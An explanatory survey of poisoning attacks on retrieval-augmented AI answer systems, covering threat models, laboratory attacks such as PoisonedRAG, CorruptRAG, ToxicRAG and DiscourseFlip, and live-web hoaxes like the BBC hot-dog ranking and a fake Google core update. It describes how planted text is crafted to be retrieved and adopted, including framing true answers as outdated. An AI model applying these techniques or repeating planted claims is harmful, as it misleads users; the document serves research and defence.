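# Attacks on AI answer systems by outsiders who can only ask questions and publish text

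## How AI answer systems use published text, and what an outsider can reach

An AI answer system, such as ChatGPT search, Perplexity or Google's AI Overviews, searches for documents and has a language model write an answer from them. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model receives a few retrieved documents together with the question, and uses both those documents and its training to write the answer. This keeps answers current and gives the user sources to check. It also means that a stranger's web page, forum comment or encyclopedia edit can be used in an answer about medicine or money. An attacker can exploit this without breaking into the system by publishing planted text, which is text intended for an answer system to retrieve and use.

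People have done much the same to ordinary search engines since the mid-1990s. In 1996 the *Boston Herald* was already using the word "spamdexing" for loading pages with extraneous search terms. Once engines began to rank pages by the links pointing to them, spammers built link farms (networks of sites that exist to link to one another) and posted links in blog comments and wikis. Search companies responded with automatic filters, penalties, and a "nofollow" tag that strips the ranking value from links that visitors post. In 2006 Google removed BMW's German site over pages that existed only to rank well. Spammers and search companies are still working against each other, and answer systems now face the same problem with one important difference. A search engine returns a list of links, and the user still has to pick one and judge it. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and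 colleagues, 2026) points out that an answer system has already chosen the sources by the time the user sees its finished synthesis and citations.

### From question to cited answer

In May, Google (2026) released a guide for website owners. One of its examples, in which somebody asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, is a good test case.

The system may answer without searching. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers to mental health questions, covers 380 requests to each of three models with search switched on. gpt-5.4-mini searched in 50.3% of them, gemini-3.5-flash showed signs of a search in 88.2%, and Perplexity's Sonar, which cannot skip the search, searched every time. An answer without a search comes from the model's parameters, so newly published text cannot affect it.

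If the system searches, it usually rewrites the question first. Google's version, which it calls "query fan-out", turns the lawn question into several simultaneous queries about the best herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and preventing weeds. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a first query to an outside search provider, then narrower ones after the initial results come back. These queries can also include the user's rough location and details from saved memories, so a vegan in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants may trigger a search for vegan ones. Two people who type the same words can therefore trigger different searches, and an outsider can't see the queries in either case.

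The queries run against an index, which is a searchable record of pages that a crawler has already collected. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode use the same index as ordinary Search, and they can use a page only if Google has indexed it and can show it with a snippet. For ChatGPT, a site has to allow OpenAI's crawler, and even then OpenAI doesn't guarantee placement. Outsiders cannot write to either index and can only publish text where a crawler is likely to find it.

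From the index, a component called the retriever selects a few documents, and a second component, the generator, writes the answer from them. The generator is the language model itself. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG and defences against them, put the whole process into two formulas. In slightly simplified notation:

R(q, D) = the k documents in D whose vectors E(Dᵢ) score highest against E(q)

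y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here q is the question, D the collection of documents, and E an encoder that turns text into a list of numbers. F is the generator, P its standing instructions, and y the answer. Commercial products add steps in between, such as a reranker that scores the candidates again for relevance and credibility. In these formulas, the operator controls E, F, P and k, the user controls q, and everyone else can influence the answer only through D.

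### Matching words and matching meaning

Retrievers come in two main kinds. A sparse retriever scores a document by the words it shares with the query, usually giving rare words more weight. A dense retriever compares numerical representations of the query and the document, produced by a neural network trained to give texts with similar meanings similar representations.

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference between sparse and dense retrieval with a question about who the bad guy is in *The Lord of the Rings*. The passage with the answer names Sala Baker as the actor who played the villain Sauron. A sparse retriever finds "lord" and "rings" in both the question and the passage but has no match for "bad guy", so many other pages about the films will score just as well. A dense retriever can match "bad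 guy" with "villain".

To compute the dense score, the 2020 system represents each text by 768 numbers and takes the dot product of the question's list and the passage's list, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. If each text had only two numbers, the question might be (0.8, 0.6), the Sauron passage (0.7, 0.7) and a passage about filming locations (0.9, −0.3). The Sauron passage would score 0.56 + 0.42 = 0.98 and the other 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54, so the Sauron passage would rank higher. Since a passage's numbers do not depend on the question, the system can compute them all in advance. This let Karpukhin and colleagues search 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each and keep a few dozen.

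On real Google queries, a dense retriever placed a passage containing the answer in its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for the standard sparse method. The sparse method did better on the SQuAD dataset (68.8% against 63.2%), where the people who wrote the questions had the passage in front of them and reused its words.

Both kinds of score measure how closely a page resembles the query, not whether it is true, so a false page about lawn weeds can score as high as an accurate one. Rankers on the open web also use other signals, which vary by product, so a page that does well in one product may not appear in another. Google ties its AI features to its core Search ranking. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), which draws on more than 150,000 answers to commercial questions, finds that the engines it covers rank pages by how well they match the rewritten queries in meaning,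 and cite mostly from the top of a ranking that is neither Google's nor Bing's.

### Snippets and full pages

Even a page at the top of the results may reach the generator only in part. A search result normally contains a title, an address and a short extract (the snippet), and reading the page itself is a separate step. OpenAI's developer documentation lists searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as three separate actions. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the equivalent documentation for Claude, describes a search followed by a fetch of the most promising results. Developers can limit how much of a page the tool returns, and the newer version lets Claude filter a page with code before the text enters the model's context. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens (word fragments) and a research paper about 125,000, so developers have a real incentive to trim.

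Models differ widely in how often they answer from search results without opening a page. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gave seven model configurations identical search results, and they answered between 2.6% and 76.0% of the test episodes this way, depending on the configuration. Answers based only on search snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, against 1.3% for answers that cited an opened page. The models determined when to open pages, so some of that gap may come from the kind of question.

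This can either exclude planted text or make it more prominent. A comment far down a long discussion thread may never reach the generator, even if the thread ranks first. But if the snippet includes the comment, the generator receives it with only a few dozen other words from that page instead of thousands.

### What different attackers can see and change

Security researchers sort attackers by access. The threat-model table by Tran and colleagues does this separately for the three parts of a RAG system. The document collection has one level, insert-only, in which the attacker can add documents but cannot read or delete existing ones. The retriever has two levels. A black-box attacker can send queries and see the results, while a white-box attacker has the parameters, architecture and source code. The generator has the same two levels, and white-box access there includes the probability the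 model assigns to each possible next token. The survey's text adds a grey-box level for cases in between, such as an attacker who sees some token probabilities, or who tunes text on a surrogate model (a stand-in for the unseen target) and hopes it also works on the target.

The table below rearranges these levels by attacker and adds the publish-only attacker, whom the survey does not list separately.

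| Attacker | Can see | Can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White-box | Internal parameters of the retriever, the generator or both | Documents tuned directly against those parameters; in some studies, the model itself |
| Grey-box | Inputs and outputs, plus some extra such as token probabilities or a surrogate model | Documents tuned with that partial information |
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Documents, which many studies let the attacker insert straight into the collection |
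| Publish-only | What any ordinary user sees | Posts, comments and edits on open platforms |

White-box access can be a realistic assumption, because many retrievers and generators are open models that anyone can download. If a company builds its own system on one of them, an attacker can download the same model and inspect its internals. The assumption is much harder to justify for closed products such as ChatGPT.

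The label "black-box" describes what an attacker knows about the models, but not what they can do to the documents. A black-box attacker might write five documents directly into a company's database, or only post on a forum that the system may never collect. Tran and colleagues justify insert-only access with the case of a database whose owner collects pages from public sites like Wikipedia, where anyone can add text. That is close to publishing, but they still assume that the owner will collect the altered page.

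Two papers from 2026 drop this assumption. The publisher in Liu and colleagues' model can register ordinary accounts and post through the normal interface, but has no access to any index, model weights, reranking logic or training data. Their experiments use only these abilities. They also describe a publisher who uses commercial tools for coordinated posting and fake engagement, which may break the host platforms' rules but requires no further access to the AI system. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies agents that run many searches for one question and write a long report. The attacker adds user-generated content, such as a Reddit comment or a Wikipedia edit, to pages that already exist, and can also query the search engine that the agent uses, as anybody can.

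### Exposure times adoption

An attacker of this sort has two hurdles to clear. The planted text has to be among the material that the generator receives, an event called exposure. Then the generator has to use it. So:

chance of changing the answer = chance of exposure × chance of adoption once exposed

Zhang and colleagues use this formula with "mention" as the measure of adoption, meaning that the report names whatever the attacker is promoting.

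In the lawn example, suppose that a researcher plants a recommendation for a made-up weedkiller on a gardening forum. A thousand people ask the question. The system runs a search for 900 of them, and the forum page appears in the results for 300. In 200 of those cases, the planted sentence is in the snippet or in the part of the page that the system opens, so exposure is 20%. If the generator repeats the recommendation in half of those 200 cases, it reaches 100 people, or 10% of those who asked.

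A very persuasive page with 90% adoption but 1% exposure reaches 9 people in a thousand, while a dull page with 30% adoption and 60% exposure reaches 180. A page that no search ever returns has zero exposure, so it reaches nobody, however well it is written.

Fan-out can raise the first factor, because more searches can give a planted page more chances to get in. One might hope that consulting many sources would have the opposite effect. If a system sends four rewritten queries, each with a 10% chance of returning the page, and the queries are independent, the chance that at least one returns it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If all four always return the same pages, the chance stays at 10%. Real queries on one topic presumably fall somewhere between.

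The formula also holds exactly only if the answer could not have contained the planted content anyway. Zhang and colleagues met this condition, since they saw no mentions without exposure in their experiments, but it usually fails for a real brand. Suppose that the generator names a real weedkiller in 15% of answers without the planted text, and in 50% when its input includes that text. With 20% exposure, the brand appears in 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 15% = 22% of answers. It would have appeared in 15% without the attack, so the attack adds only 7 points. A study that reported 22% as the success rate would overstate the effect by a factor of about three.

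Much of the research measures only one of the two factors. As Zhang and colleagues note, work on poisoning RAG systems generally assumes that the attacker can write to the collection. Work on generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing or placing content so that answer systems cite it, tends to use a fixed set of search results and so assumes retrieval. They regard getting retrieved on the open web as a much harder problem, hard enough to sustain a conventional search-optimisation industry worth more than $80 billion a year. So a paper's "attack success rate", the share of questions on which the attack meets its goal, means little unless the reader knows what the goal was and whether the study assumed exposure.

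Adoption is also hard to measure. Researchers usually count citations (the answer lists the planted page as a source), mentions (the answer repeats its content), or both. A system can cite a Reddit thread for an innocent comment and ignore the planted one below it, which counts as a citation without a mention. It can also repeat a page's content without citing it, because systems consult more pages than they credit. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined about 14,000 answers from spring 2025 and found that Perplexity's Sonar visited roughly ten relevant pages per query and cited three or four. They suspect that OpenAI's logs left out pages that the model had used. If so, outsiders cannot reliably observe which pages a model used.

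*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) treats whether a source is selected separately from how much it influences the answer's text. Liu and colleagues put distinctive markers, such as invented names or figures, in their posts and track them separately from the links. A marker in an answer is better evidence than a link that the system used the post's content.

### What an outsider may plant, and when it takes effect

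Planted text can carry a false claim, a promotion or an instruction, and each calls for a different remedy. A false claim can in principle be checked against other sources. But on a subject with little reliable material, known as a data void, a few pages may dominate the results and leave nothing to check against. False claims can also reach answers without an attacker, as when AI Overviews recommended adding glue to pizza sauce based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke.

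Promotion is harder to judge. A claim that one weedkiller is better than another may be an opinion, or even true, and the deception is often about who is speaking and who paid, so fact-checking does not help much. Google addresses promotion through its spam policy, which forbids making separate pages for every variation of a query if the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI responses. The publisher's purpose is hard to establish from a page.

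An instruction in a web page tries to make the model follow the page instead of the user, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. Tran and colleagues separate such text from misleading evidence, and Liu and colleagues exclude it from their study, in which posts are supposed to work as normal evidence. The distinction matters for defence because a model that ignored every command in a web page could still treat the page's false claims as evidence.

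The effects described so far all occur at the time of the search. They can begin once a crawler collects the page, and they should fade after the page disappears, though with a delay if the system keeps cached copies. Published text can also affect answers through training, if a developer collects it and the next model learns from it. This route is slower and less certain, but its effects would reach answers that involve no search, and deleting the page would not undo them. The same page can affect answers both ways. Google tells site owners that its generative search models use crawlable public content to learn patterns as well as to ground their responses.

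The two routes also interact. *What Drives AI Citations?* reports that what a model learned in training affects what it searches for and which results it picks. This makes it hard to tell which route produced an answer about a well-known brand or a familiar political claim. Experimenters avoid this problem by inventing a concept that was not on the web before the experiment. If an existing model describes the concept a few days later, it cannot have learned it in training.

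## PoisonedRAG and later laboratory tests on fixed collections of documents

Most measurements of adoption come from experiments in which the researchers put the planted text into the collection themselves. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) established the usual design. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer in advance (in the paper's running example, that Tim Cook is the head of OpenAI), adds a few texts to the collection, and succeeds if the system gives that answer. The attacker cannot read the collection or query the generator, and in the black-box version cannot query the retriever either. An ordinary ChatGPT user has more information, since they can ask the question and read the reply, but they cannot write directly into the collection.

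### The 2024 experiment

For M chosen questions, the attack tries to maximise

success rate = (1/M) × Σᵢ 1[F(qᵢ, R(qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = aᵢ]

R, F and D are the retriever, generator and collection, as before. Γ is the set of planted texts, aᵢ is the false answer chosen for question qᵢ, and 1[…] is 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 otherwise.

An attacker who cannot see D or the inner workings of F cannot solve this directly, so Zou and colleagues split it into two conditions. The retrieval condition requires the planted text to be among the k documents that the retriever selects. The generation condition requires the generator to give the false answer when the planted text is its only context. These correspond closely to exposure and adoption, except that the generation condition tests the planted text alone, while in practice the generator usually receives it alongside competing texts.

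The conditions can conflict. On one of the test collections, the retriever reliably selected texts that only resembled the question, but these texts produced the false answer for just 3% of questions. False passages written without regard to retrieval produced it for 69%. PoisonedRAG's texts, which have one part for each condition, produced it for 97%.

PoisonedRAG tested its attack on three collections. Natural Questions and HotpotQA, both drawn from Wikipedia, hold about 2.7 million and 5.2 million texts, and MS-MARCO holds 8.8 million from web pages found through Bing. For each collection, the researchers picked 100 questions with short factual answers, used GPT-4 to invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. A dense retriever called Contriever then passed the five best matches to the generator. The eight generators tested were PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and five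 open models from the Llama 2 and Vicuna families.

With PaLM 2, the black-box attack produced the chosen false answer for 97% of questions on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. The rate was at least 88% across all eight generators and three collections. A white-box version, tuned using the retriever's parameters, did about equally well. All these generators are now several generations old, so the percentages are best read as historical results.

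Five texts in 2.7 million is a tiny fraction, but the generator never sees the whole collection. It sees five passages, and on Natural Questions 96% of those were planted. The figure was 100% on HotpotQA and 89% on MS-MARCO. In most cases, then, PaLM 2 had little or nothing in front of it that contradicted the false answer. Zou and colleagues also ran a version in which they fixed how many of the five passages were planted:

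| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The first row seems more informative about the open web than the headline result, because an outsider will rarely control every retrieved passage. A single false passage among four ordinary ones still produced the false answer about half the time. Further dilution also helped less than one might expect. With 50 passages retrieved on HotpotQA and only five planted, the false answer still appeared for 41% of questions.

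The scoring was slightly lenient. An answer counted as a success if it contained the false answer anywhere, and in one case GPT-4 assigned the false answer to an alternate universe before giving the correct one. When the researchers checked the answers by hand, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions dropped from 97% to 92%. The rate against PaLM 2 rose by a point, so the overall result is much the same.

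### One planted text instead of five

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that PoisonedRAG relies on planting more texts than there are relevant passages. They checked 50 ordinary questions from Natural Questions and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five. Five planted texts outnumber those passages, but they also take more effort to place and are easier to notice. Their attack, CorruptRAG, is limited to one planted text per question.

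A PoisonedRAG text states the false answer without addressing the other passages that the retriever finds. The main change in CorruptRAG is that the text also gives the generator a reason to discount those passages, by presenting the correct answer as out of date. This exploits language models' tendency to favour information that looks recent. The attacker must know the correct answer, but it is usually easy to look up. In a second variant, a language model rewrites the text as ordinary prose so that it can also affect answers to related questions.

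Zhang, Chen and colleagues used the same three collections, 100 questions from each, and four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini). CorruptRAG's two variants produced the chosen false answer for 84% to 98% of questions, depending on the model and collection. PoisonedRAG, limited to one text, did so for 52% to 83%. CorruptRAG's rates stayed about the same when the retriever passed on 30 passages instead of five. That is hard to explain if the models simply follow the majority of passages, and it suggests that what a planted text says about competing passages can matter more than how many of them there are.

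The results of a third attack are less clear-cut. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) also plants one document per question. In each document, the accepted answer used to be right, but an invented event has overturned it and various authorities now agree on the new one. Lu, Li and colleagues tested the attack on four small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The false answer appeared for 86–91% of questions in Natural Questions, 74–80% in HotpotQA and 61–63% in MS-MARCO.

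They also reran the older attacks with one document each, which allows a comparison across papers. In every row, success means the system gave the attacker's chosen false answer.

| Attack, with one planted text | Tested by | Generators | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG | Zou and colleagues | PaLM 2 | 44–54% |
| PoisonedRAG | Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Four GPT models | 52–83% |
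| PoisonedRAG | Lu and colleagues | Four small open models | 22–46% |
| CorruptRAG | Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Four GPT models | 84–98% |
| CorruptRAG | Lu and colleagues | Four small open models | 28–77% |
| ToxicRAG | Lu and colleagues | Four small open models | 61–91% |

CorruptRAG's success rate is much lower in the later paper than in the paper that introduced it. The two papers use different generators, retrievers and scoring, so it is hard to say which difference is responsible. Comparing attacks across papers by their success rates is therefore risky, even if the datasets have the same names.

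The dataset names are also misleading here, because Lu and colleagues searched only part of each collection. For Natural Questions, they indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages and added 100 planted documents, one for each question, so nearly half the index was planted. For HotpotQA, a third of the index was planted. It is therefore unsurprising that the retriever found at least one planted document for every question in both datasets.

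MS-MARCO, with 9,139 clean passages, is the most realistic of the three. There, ToxicRAG's planted documents were retrieved less often than those of one-document PoisonedRAG, but were much more likely to produce the false answer once retrieved. At least one ToxicRAG document reached the generator for 66% of questions, and the false answer appeared for 61–63%. Unless some of those false answers arose by chance, the generators adopted the claim at least nine times in ten when they saw it. One-document PoisonedRAG had its planted text retrieved for 88% of questions but succeeded on only 34–43%.

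I would not put much weight on the ranking of the attacks, however, and neither do Lu and colleagues, who claim no statistical significance.

Each figure comes from a single run, and the same setup gives 88% in the paper's main comparison on Natural Questions but 71% in its later test of retrievers. That 17-point gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over its strongest rival anywhere in the main comparison (0 to 11 points).

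If an attacker can add documents directly to the collection, one is often enough for the attack to succeed. The success rate depends heavily on the model that generates the answer and on the other documents the retriever returns.

### Vague answers and shifted opinions

Attackers can also try to keep a system from giving a useful answer. Earlier "jamming" attacks planted documents that made a system refuse to answer, which users and operators notice quickly. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (April 2026), Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues instead aim for what they call soft failure, a fluent answer that contains nothing useful. Asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California", an affected system discusses the song at some length but never commits to an answer, because its sources supposedly conflict. The attack exploits the caution that developers train into their models. Users who get such a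 reply will probably blame a lack of good sources.

The attack plants one document per question. An auxiliary language model drafts the document and revises it over several rounds, guided by a score for how useful the resulting answer is. The tests used 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FiQA (a set of financial questions). The system could answer all of them properly before the attack. An attack counted as successful if the answer fell into the vague but compliant range of the usefulness score. With Llama 2 and Mistral models, the attack succeeded on 82–92% of questions from Natural Questions, 80–82% from HotpotQA and 94–98% from FiQA. Outright refusals stayed below 15% throughout.

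The financial questions may make the attack look more effective than it is. Cruder methods also did well on them, with an adapted PoisonedRAG reaching 69–84%, so it may be easy to make a model hedge about money. The main generators date from 2023, and the paper's tests on commercial models are limited.

In *DiscourseFlip* (June 2026), Gong, Chen and colleagues try to shift a system's opinion on a topic by influencing its answers to related questions. For example, an attacker who wants to spread the view that AI stocks are a bubble could target questions about Microsoft's shares or the dot-com crash, without targeting the bubble question itself. Each answer may look reasonable by itself, and a safeguard that keeps the system neutral on the central topic may not cover the related questions.

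The experiment used 40 topics from politics, sport, entertainment and society, with 5,843 questions in total and ten planted documents per topic. The background collection came from real search results, cut into about 679,000 pieces. A separate model scored each answer as opposing, neutral or supportive, and the attack succeeded on a question if the score moved in the intended direction. The result depended strongly on the retriever:

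| Retriever | Questions with a planted document among the top five | Questions whose answer shifted as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BGE | 39–44% | 27–33% |
| DPR | 21–23% | 14–18% |
| Qwen-Embedding | 13–16% | 12–14% |

Part of the last column is probably noise. When Gong and colleagues ran an adapted PoisonedRAG with the Qwen retriever, planted documents reached the generator for about 1% of questions, yet 4–6% of answers shifted as intended. Most of those shifts cannot have come from the planted text. Subtracting four or five points from DiscourseFlip's figures leaves a clear effect with BGE and a modest one with Qwen. According to the paper's reference list, the two generators, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, were "abliterated" versions, modified to remove their tendency to refuse. Standard versions might have been more reluctant to take sides.

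Gong and colleagues also tested whether manipulated answers change people's opinions, in a study with 81 students. One group questioned a manipulated system about Joe Biden and LeBron James, in four rounds per topic. About 52% moved towards the intended opinion, while opinions in a control group with a clean system stayed largely stable. A third group used the manipulated system and looked for signs of bias. Only 22% identified Biden as the target, and 7% identified James.

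The paper treats this as evidence that users hardly notice the manipulation, which seems too strong. On the Biden topic, another 52% suspected manipulation but thought it concerned something else, so about three-quarters of the group sensed that something was wrong. However, unlike ordinary users, they had been told to look for it.

### Direct entry, known questions and a static collection

All these attackers write directly into the collection. Zou and colleagues defend this assumption by citing an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. But in their own Wikipedia experiment, they took a copy of the English edition from December 2018, divided it into 21 million passages, and added five more per question as separate entries, without editing any existing text. The attack succeeded on 94–100% of questions, but the experiment did not test whether volunteer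 editors would remove the planted passages or whether a crawler would find them.

In later papers, Lu and colleagues leave outside their scope whether a real system would let an attacker add documents to its collection, and Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may work less well where operators check the origin of documents or filter spam. Assuming that an attacker can add documents is reasonable for a company knowledge base that any employee can add to, and perhaps for a small index built from a public wiki. It is less realistic for web search, where a new page has to get into the index and then outrank established ones.

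CorruptRAG's success rates therefore almost entirely measure how often the system adopts the false answer once the planted text is retrieved. In one of its best results, the retriever found the planted text for 98% of questions and the system gave the false answer for 97%.

The attacker also usually knows the question. The attack usually works without the exact wording, since PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 79–93% of questions when Zou and colleagues paraphrased them. But planted texts rarely affect other questions. In a test of 1,000 other questions, the retriever returned a planted text for 0.3%, and none of the answers changed. DiscourseFlip covers many more questions per document, but the researchers tested it on the same questions they used to build the documents. When a commercial system splits a request into several hidden searches, an attacker knows much less about the queries a planted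 text must match.

Finally, the collection does not change during the experiment, so nobody publishes a correction or deletes a page, and the retriever generally ranks texts by similarity alone, ignoring the site's reputation. Making the system even slightly more realistic can weaken the attacks. Many systems cut documents into chunks and rerank the candidates, and *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that existing attacks become far less effective under these conditions, although a version designed for them recovers much of the effect. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and found that success fell significantly on expanded versions of the standard datasets, but that more elaborate RAG designs remained susceptible.

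*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tests an attack that works only if the system retrieves two planted documents together. Purely dense retrieval returned both in 38% of cases, and a hybrid of dense and sparse retrieval never did. The paper also provides some of the few results on recent generators. The attack changed the output as intended in 7 of 15 scenarios with GPT-5.3, 9 of 15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 of 15 with Llama 4. Fifteen scenarios are too few to tell GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 apart, but newer generators clearly still use planted text when they receive it.

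## False facts planted by researchers, journalists and pranksters

PoisonedRAG and its successors put their false passages directly into a collection, so they don't show whether an ordinary post would reach a commercial system. A few researchers, journalists and pranksters have published false claims on parts of the live web where anybody can post, and they or others later asked AI answer systems about those claims. These tests are small and mostly informal, but unlike the laboratory ones, they cover both whether a system finds a false claim and whether the system then uses that claim in an answer.

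### Sixty questions to ChatGPT and Perplexity

*The RAG Paradox* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the most systematic test. The paradox is that answer systems list their sources to earn users' trust, but the list also shows attackers which sites the systems read. Hiding the list would leave honest users unable to check answers. In a pilot, the team invented a person named Vyrelin Drosamir and published a profile on LinkedIn and Wikipedia. ChatGPT and Perplexity both used the profile in their answers.

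For the main test, the researchers prepared questions about invented people, rare species, everyday matters and consumer products, which differed in how much material was available. The invented people appeared only in profiles the researchers had posted on sites such as LinkedIn and Blogger, while the web already had a moderate amount of material on the everyday and product questions. The researchers first checked that both systems answered the questions correctly from retrieved documents. They then published texts that supported wrong answers and asked the questions again. In the table, "cited" is the share of questions for which the answer listed a planted text as a source.

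| Subject | Questions | ChatGPT: cited | ChatGPT: accuracy | Perplexity: cited | Perplexity: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented people | 20 | 75% | 100% → 40% | 100% | 100% → 30% |
| Rare species | 20 | 25% | 100% → 75% | 100% | 100% → 30% |
| Everyday matters | 10 | 10% | 100% → 90% | 50% | 100% → 50% |
| Products | 10 | 10% | 100% → 90% | 70% | 100% → 30% |

ChatGPT's drop to 90% on everyday questions reflects one wrong answer in ten. The 95% confidence interval for its true error rate runs from under 1% to about 45%, and for Perplexity, which made five errors in ten, it runs from 19% to 81%. Each group of 20 questions consists of five questions about each of four people or species. Questions about the same person or species probably succeed or fail together, so the effective sample may be closer to four than to 20.

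The starting accuracy was 100% because of how Choi and colleagues chose the questions. Answer systems vary from one run to the next, so a few answers might have gone wrong anyway, and the team reports no comparison group without planted text. It is also hard to tell what the team counted as wrong, because for ten of the 20 questions about invented people, the answer listed as correct only repeats a name or phrase from the question.

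But chance is very unlikely to explain the whole effect. Perplexity cited a planted text on 52 of the 60 questions and gave 40 wrong answers, while ChatGPT cited one on 22 and gave 19 wrong answers (counts calculated from the reported percentages). Some of the errors would matter to a real user. For example, Perplexity first said that Americans might be able to pay for an Oura Ring, a wearable health tracker, from tax-advantaged health accounts. After the researchers published a false claim about a rule change, it said that Americans could not.

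So an outsider with ordinary accounts could change answers in both products, and Perplexity was probably the easier target at the time. The test was much too small to give a reliable success rate for either.

### The hot-dog champion

The best-known demonstration used one web page. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, posted an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says that the other names were invented people and real reporters who had given permission, and that the site gets little traffic.

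Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT were all repeating the ranking as fact, but Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Claude may have been more discerning, or may not have picked up the page yet. Outsiders cannot tell whether Claude rejected the claim or had not seen it. Retellings tend to include only the explanation that flatters Claude. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source* (2026), for example, says simply that Claude didn't bite.

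Gizmodo repeated the questions after the BBC published its story and got different answers. Google's AI Overview now said that no prominent tech journalists had a reputation for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT gave a hypothetical ranking of other famous reporters and, with more prompting, described Germain's title as misinformation and linked to his post. Gizmodo takes this as a sign that the companies had intervened, but the answers could also have changed because the systems retrieved the BBC report and other articles explaining the hoax, which were online by then.

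The general method still worked on Google. Germain had also published a page about imaginary traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When the Scientific American host searched for them during the interview, the AI Overview described them as real people.

Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* tried to displace Germain by publishing an article that said she had won the title at a later contest in Paris, but the system she was trying to influence still named him. Germain, who could not remember whether the system was Google's or ChatGPT, thinks this happened because several pages now repeated his claim, including the BBC report that called it false. If he is right, debunking a planted claim can also make it easier to retrieve. But his explanation is a guess about one failed attempt, and it does not fit well with Gizmodo's finding that the title had disappeared.

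In the same interview, Germain says that in about 44% of cases where a user asks for the best of something, ChatGPT cites a company's own blog post that ranks the company first. Search Engine Journal attributes the figure to a study by Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, of more than 26,000 pages that ChatGPT had cited. In that study, however, the 44% covers "best of" lists of every kind, only some of which come from companies that ranked themselves first.

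### A Google update that never happened

Germain got the idea from Lily Ray, a search optimisation consultant who had run a similar test in January. Google occasionally makes broad changes to its ranking, called core updates, which website owners follow closely because their traffic depends on them. *The AI Slop Loop* (Ray, 2026) describes how she published an AI-written article about a January core update that never happened, with an added joke about leftover pizza.

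Within 24 hours, AI Overviews confirmed the update, repeated the pizza detail and linked it to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT repeated the story too, but noted that the announcement did not match Google's official communications.

Ray writes that her site was the only source for the update, but a forum thread from the time makes this less certain. In *Google AI Reporting on Fake Core Update News Reports*, foxyalicia (2026) complained on 26 January that Google's AI was giving a detailed account of an "Authenticity Update" and that several websites were carrying stories about core updates that had never happened. These sites may have copied Ray, who later found that scrapers had spread her article, or they may have made up their own updates, since publishers sometimes put up such pages in advance to catch early searches. The pizza joke is therefore better evidence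 of her article's influence than the update itself, because the joke almost certainly came from her page or a copy of it, whereas AI Overviews could have found a false January update elsewhere.

As a side effect, Ray's article confused foxyalicia, a user in the same thread, who did not know what to believe because a recognised expert seemed to be confirming the update. Ray replied that day that the article was an experiment and that she had removed the page from search indexes.

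Ray's article also covers an earlier case that others have confused with her test. In autumn 2025 she asked Perplexity for industry news and got a description of a "Perspective" core update from that September. No such update had happened, and Perplexity's two citations led to AI-generated posts on marketing agencies' blogs. Ray came across the false claim as a user, but Something Inc., a marketing firm, retells the case as an experiment in which she invented the update and planted it in a handful of posts. Apparently no attacker was involved. Careless publishers produced the falsehood, probably by copying one another's AI-written text, and the answer system treated the copies as confirmation.

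Search Engine Journal's *SEO Test Shows It’s Trivial To Rank Misinformation On Google* reports a third variation. Jon Goodey, another search specialist, noticed that an AI tool helping him with a newsletter had made up a Google core update for March 2026. He deliberately published the claim, and some independent consultants passed it on without checking. This case is harder to interpret because Google did release a core update that March.

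### The president and the rabies story

In June 2026 Search Assist, the feature that puts short AI answers in DuckDuckGo's search results, stated that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. The answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", corrected the result and promised updates. The best record of the incident is AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026).

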